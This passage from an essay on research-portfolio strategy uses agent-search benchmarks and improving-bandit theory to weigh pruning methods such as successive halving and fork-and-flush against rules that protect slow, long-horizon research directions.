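However, *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) found that about 14% of the learning curves in a large database are clearly ill-behaved. A learning curve shows how a model's performance changes as it gets more training data. In some of the ill-behaved curves, more data makes the model worse for a while, and in others performance suddenly jumps. The share of ill-behaved curves ranges from under 2% for decision trees to 58% for one type of support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Halving is less reliable when curves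 cross, so a lab would want to know whether its research directions have well-behaved curves before it starts cutting.

Halving can also work on research agents. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search setups, which are rules for deciding which earlier attempts an agent builds on. It tested them with four language models on three math problems, such as packing circles as tightly as possible. Across the 12 combinations, no setup was reliably better than one that always builds on the best attempt so far, and the highest-scoring setup varied between combinations.

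Because nobody could tell in advance which setup to use, they tested a policy of starting several and dropping the weak ones. Scores after a tenth of a run were a poor guide to the final ranking, with a rank correlation between 0 and 0.47 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship). Halfway through, the correlation was above 0.7 for 11 of the 12 combinations. The best policy started 12 runs and cut them to five after a quarter of a full run, two after half, and one after three quarters. It averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.54% for five complete runs of randomly chosen setups using the same total compute.

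That gain is small and comes from resampling recorded runs, but every pruning schedule the researchers report in their main comparison beat the complete runs on average. Cutting too many runs at the start could still lower the score. For one combination, keeping only one of 17 runs after the first quarter gave a score of 45%, while finishing five runs gave 51%. If research directions are anything like these runs, the lab in the 16-direction example makes its first cut too early, when the good direction has had a tenth of the compute it needs.

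### Short trials inside a long project

Probing and persisting don't have to compete, because a lab can also use short trials to keep a long project from getting stuck. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) did this at Microsoft Research in *Fork-and-Flush*. They first ran the same agent eight times on one programming-contest problem. The runs leveled off at scores ranging from 68 to 100, and much more computing didn't close the gaps.

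To see why, the researchers had a language model judge which solutions took similar approaches, then used its judgments to map the solutions. Each run mostly stayed in one region, which they call an idea basin. An agent that settled in a poor basin early could spend days refining a poor idea.

Their remedy starts with four agents working separately, and the one with the highest score continues alone. After a third of the budget is used, and again after two thirds, four new agents start from the current agent's files but not its chat history. Each gets about 6% of the budget, and the researchers' software selects the highest scorer to continue.

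The test covered 13 research and engineering tasks, with runs lasting up to several days. On a scale from 0 (the worst result on a task) to 1 (the best), fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs. All three methods spent the same total on AI models. The short trials in fork-and-flush took up roughly 72% of its budget, and three out of four were not continued. The winning line of work therefore received less than half the budget, but it usually produced a better result than a run that received all of it.

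On 11 of the tasks, the researchers also tested the two parts of the method separately:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One uninterrupted run | 0.45 |
| Clearing the chat history only | 0.55 |
| Four parallel trials only, keeping the history | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.71 |

The benefit of clearing the history fits earlier results from Zhang and colleagues, whose system kept measurements and discarded conversations. An agent can apparently persist with a project better without a record of why it made its earlier choices.

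The uninterrupted run had the best average on only one of the 13 tasks, which was to break 200 encryption puzzles of varying difficulty. It solved 155 on average, compared with 145 for fork-and-flush. Clearing the history alone lowered the average to 148, so the agent may have needed reasoning that its files didn't record. Parallel trials alone lowered it to 147, so dividing the budget probably hurt too. These runs were unusually long, typically 83 hours, but length by itself doesn't explain the result, because fork-and-flush doubled the score on another task where runs typically took 107 hours.

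Selection among the trials is fork-and-flush's weak point for slow directions. In each later round, two of the four agents had instructions to try a fundamentally different approach and accept worse results at first. But the software selected the agent with the highest score after 6% of the budget, so an approach that took longer to recover would have lost. The instruction had no measurable effect on which agent the software selected.

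### Plentiful and scarce improvements

How widely agents should search also depends on how easy it is to find improvements. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six research agents the same model, code editor and budget of 100 experiments on each of 18 machine-learning tasks. A greedy agent, which kept a change only if it improved the score, nearly tied for first place with a far more complex agent that explored many branches.

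The overall result was a tie, but results differed greatly between tasks. The researchers divided the tasks by how quickly the agents' changes had led to gains. They then added a seventh agent, which starts greedily and switches to several branches after 50 experiments without a meaningful gain.

| Agent | Nine tasks with plentiful improvements | Nine tasks with scarce improvements |
|---|---|---|
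| Greedy | 0.349 (first of seven) | 0.035 (sixth) |
| Greedy, then several branches | 0.345 (second) | 0.071 (first) |

Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks using the agents' own results, so the comparison is partly circular. A lab also can't use this sorting to identify which kind of task it has before the agents start. The switching agent avoids this problem by using greedy search as a probe, and its overall average of 0.208 was slightly better than the best original agent's 0.193.

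The same data allow a rough test of the assumption behind halving. On tasks with plentiful improvements, runs that made their first gain earlier tended to finish higher, with a rank correlation of −0.44 between the step of the first gain and the final score. On tasks where improvements were scarce, the correlation was 0.02. These figures combine different tasks, so the first correlation may partly reflect easy tasks producing both early gains and high scores. But long-horizon bets belong with the scarce cases almost by definition, and there a late first gain did not predict a lower final score.

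A lab can also explore less as its budget runs out. *PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps its untested plans available and picks each direction at random, with probability proportional to the direction's average score raised to the power 1/*r*. Here *r* is the share of the budget left, and the power is capped at 10. If one direction scores 0.8 and another 0.4, the better one is twice as likely to get the next attempt when the budget is full, four times as likely when half is left, and 1,024 times as likely when a tenth is left. On 12 AI research tasks, this agent earned 10.3% more reward than a greedy agent with the same token budget, in about half as many attempts.

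This is gentler than halving because no direction has to be dropped after one bad round. But a slow direction that scores only 0.05 would be 16 times less likely than the leader to get the first attempt, and 256 times less likely by the middle of the budget. The agent's budget also counts only the tokens that models read and write, so a direction that needs few tokens would use little of the budget even if it needed many chips.

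### Directions that show nothing for years

None of these experiments tests a research direction that shows no sign of progress for a long time. In FML-bench, every experiment had to finish within 40 minutes. The tasks used for fork-and-flush could take days, but agents got a score whenever they submitted a solution. Gupta and colleagues also scored every attempt. The results are good evidence about how agents can escape a weak idea, but much weaker evidence about how long a lab should wait for a strong idea to produce results.

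Better search rules can't fully solve that problem. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) studies choices, such as which research area to pursue, in which an option yields more the longer someone invests in it. Suppose one option yields nothing for the first half of the budget and high rewards after that, while the others never yield anything. No rule based on results can tell them apart until it is too late to switch.

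Even if every option improves steadily from the start, the share of the best possible reward that an allocation rule can guarantee is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of options, so an agent that proposes four times as many directions roughly halves the guarantee. This is a worst case, and real directions come with other information, such as theory and the history of similar ideas. But a lab that wants slow directions to survive will have to protect some of them before their scores justify it.

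### Rules that protect slow bets

The lab with 16 directions can do this and still probe. Suppose it gives every direction one unit and, if nothing stands out, picks five at random and funds each up to a total of 10 units. This uses 61 of the 64 units.

| Rule | Finds a direction that shows after 1 unit | Finds a direction that shows after 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Successive halving | 100% | 13% |
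| Six directions in full | 38% | 38% |
| One look at all 16, then five in full | 100% | 31% |

Looking once at every direction uses little of the budget. Halving loses the slow direction because it keeps making cuts when the scores contain no information. With 128 units, the lab can look at all 16 directions and still fund 12 in full, as many as it could without looking, so when labor is cheap, the first look hardly reduces what the lab can fund. In practice, the hard part is ignoring the first scores when they are only noise.

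**A reserved share of compute.** A lab can set aside some of its compute for directions that it won't judge by early results. Li and colleagues' method, Hyperband, does something similar. It divides its budget about equally among several versions of halving, from one that starts many candidates and drops most of them quickly to one that trains every candidate in full. They recommend five versions for most problems, so about a fifth of the budget goes to candidates that can't be stopped early. Running all five takes about five times as much compute as running one, but the user doesn't have to know in advance how soon good candidates will stand out.

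Reserving compute for slow projects means giving up what it would have produced elsewhere. In the earlier investment example with cheap probes, moving 20% of the budget to slow projects would cut the average payoff by about 14%, as long as the good quick projects didn't run out. The reserve would make up for that loss only if a slow success were worth at least three and a half times what the funder thought. So the case for a large reserve depends on whether funders seriously undervalue slow work or the supply of good quick projects is limited. A reserve also gives people a reason to describe ordinary projects as long-term, so someone has to spend time checking.

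The lab can set a **fixed minimum term**, promising each chosen direction a certain amount of compute or time before anyone may close it. Hopeless directions then get the full term too, which leaves room for fewer starts. The length of the term is also hard to choose. In the 16-direction example, a term of 15 units instead of 10 lowers the chance of success from 38% to 25%, because the budget covers only four directions. A term of nine units lowers it to zero. If the lab is unsure how long a direction needs, it is probably better to err on the long side, at least when a direction that stops just short is worth nothing.

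A minimum term must also commit the agents to the research direction. In the shadow evaluations, barring an agent from writing its paper for 48 hours didn't make it explore more. If a direction needs scarce chips, guaranteeing agent time won't be enough to protect it.

Blum and Ravichandran offer a simple stopping criterion that can be written in advance: a lab picks a direction at random, continues as long as it is on pace for a target, and otherwise moves to another. If the target is 20 points in five years, a direction needs 4 points after one year and 8 after two. When progress slows over time, as it often does, the best direction never falls behind this pace unless the target is too high. But the slow direction from the benchmark example, which gains half a point in its first year and 20 by its fifth, would fail its first review.

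The lab could require less progress at the start. If the requirement grows with the cube of the time elapsed, it is 0.16 points after one year, 1.3 after two and 4.3 after three. The slow direction now passes its first review, but since scores in that example vary by 2 points from run to run, a hopeless direction could easily last until the third year. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) shows how to choose the shape of the requirement curve from records of similar past problems. Its guarantees apply only to curves that require at least as much early progress as the straight line, so a lab that wants to allow for slow starts has to rely more on its own judgment.

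The criteria can be based on a comparison between model sizes instead of a score. Before its first probe, the continual-learning team could have agreed to stop only if forgetting was no lower in a medium-sized model than in a small one. Testing the medium-sized model might cost another $100,000 or more, which is little compared with the $3.9 million decision that depends on it. It would also address the most plausible reason the first result might be misleading.

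Criteria that sound sensible can still fail in practice. Cai and colleagues originally planned to start new trials whenever an agent stalled, but 15 of 25 runs spent their whole budget without meeting the definition of a stall. In some, tiny gains kept restarting the wait for a stall. They switched to a fixed schedule, which can't respond to what happens in a run but does start new trials. The switching agent in FML-bench did use a stall rule successfully, with a threshold that ignored tiny gains.

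Written criteria also prevent a lab from reacting to news. If a competitor solves the problem in the second year, a lab that promised to continue until the fifth wastes three years of compute. The lab can allow exceptions for events outside the project, such as a competing result or a proof that the idea can't work, but not for disappointing interim scores. People will argue about whether a given case qualifies, and settling those arguments takes some of the expert time that the criteria would otherwise save.
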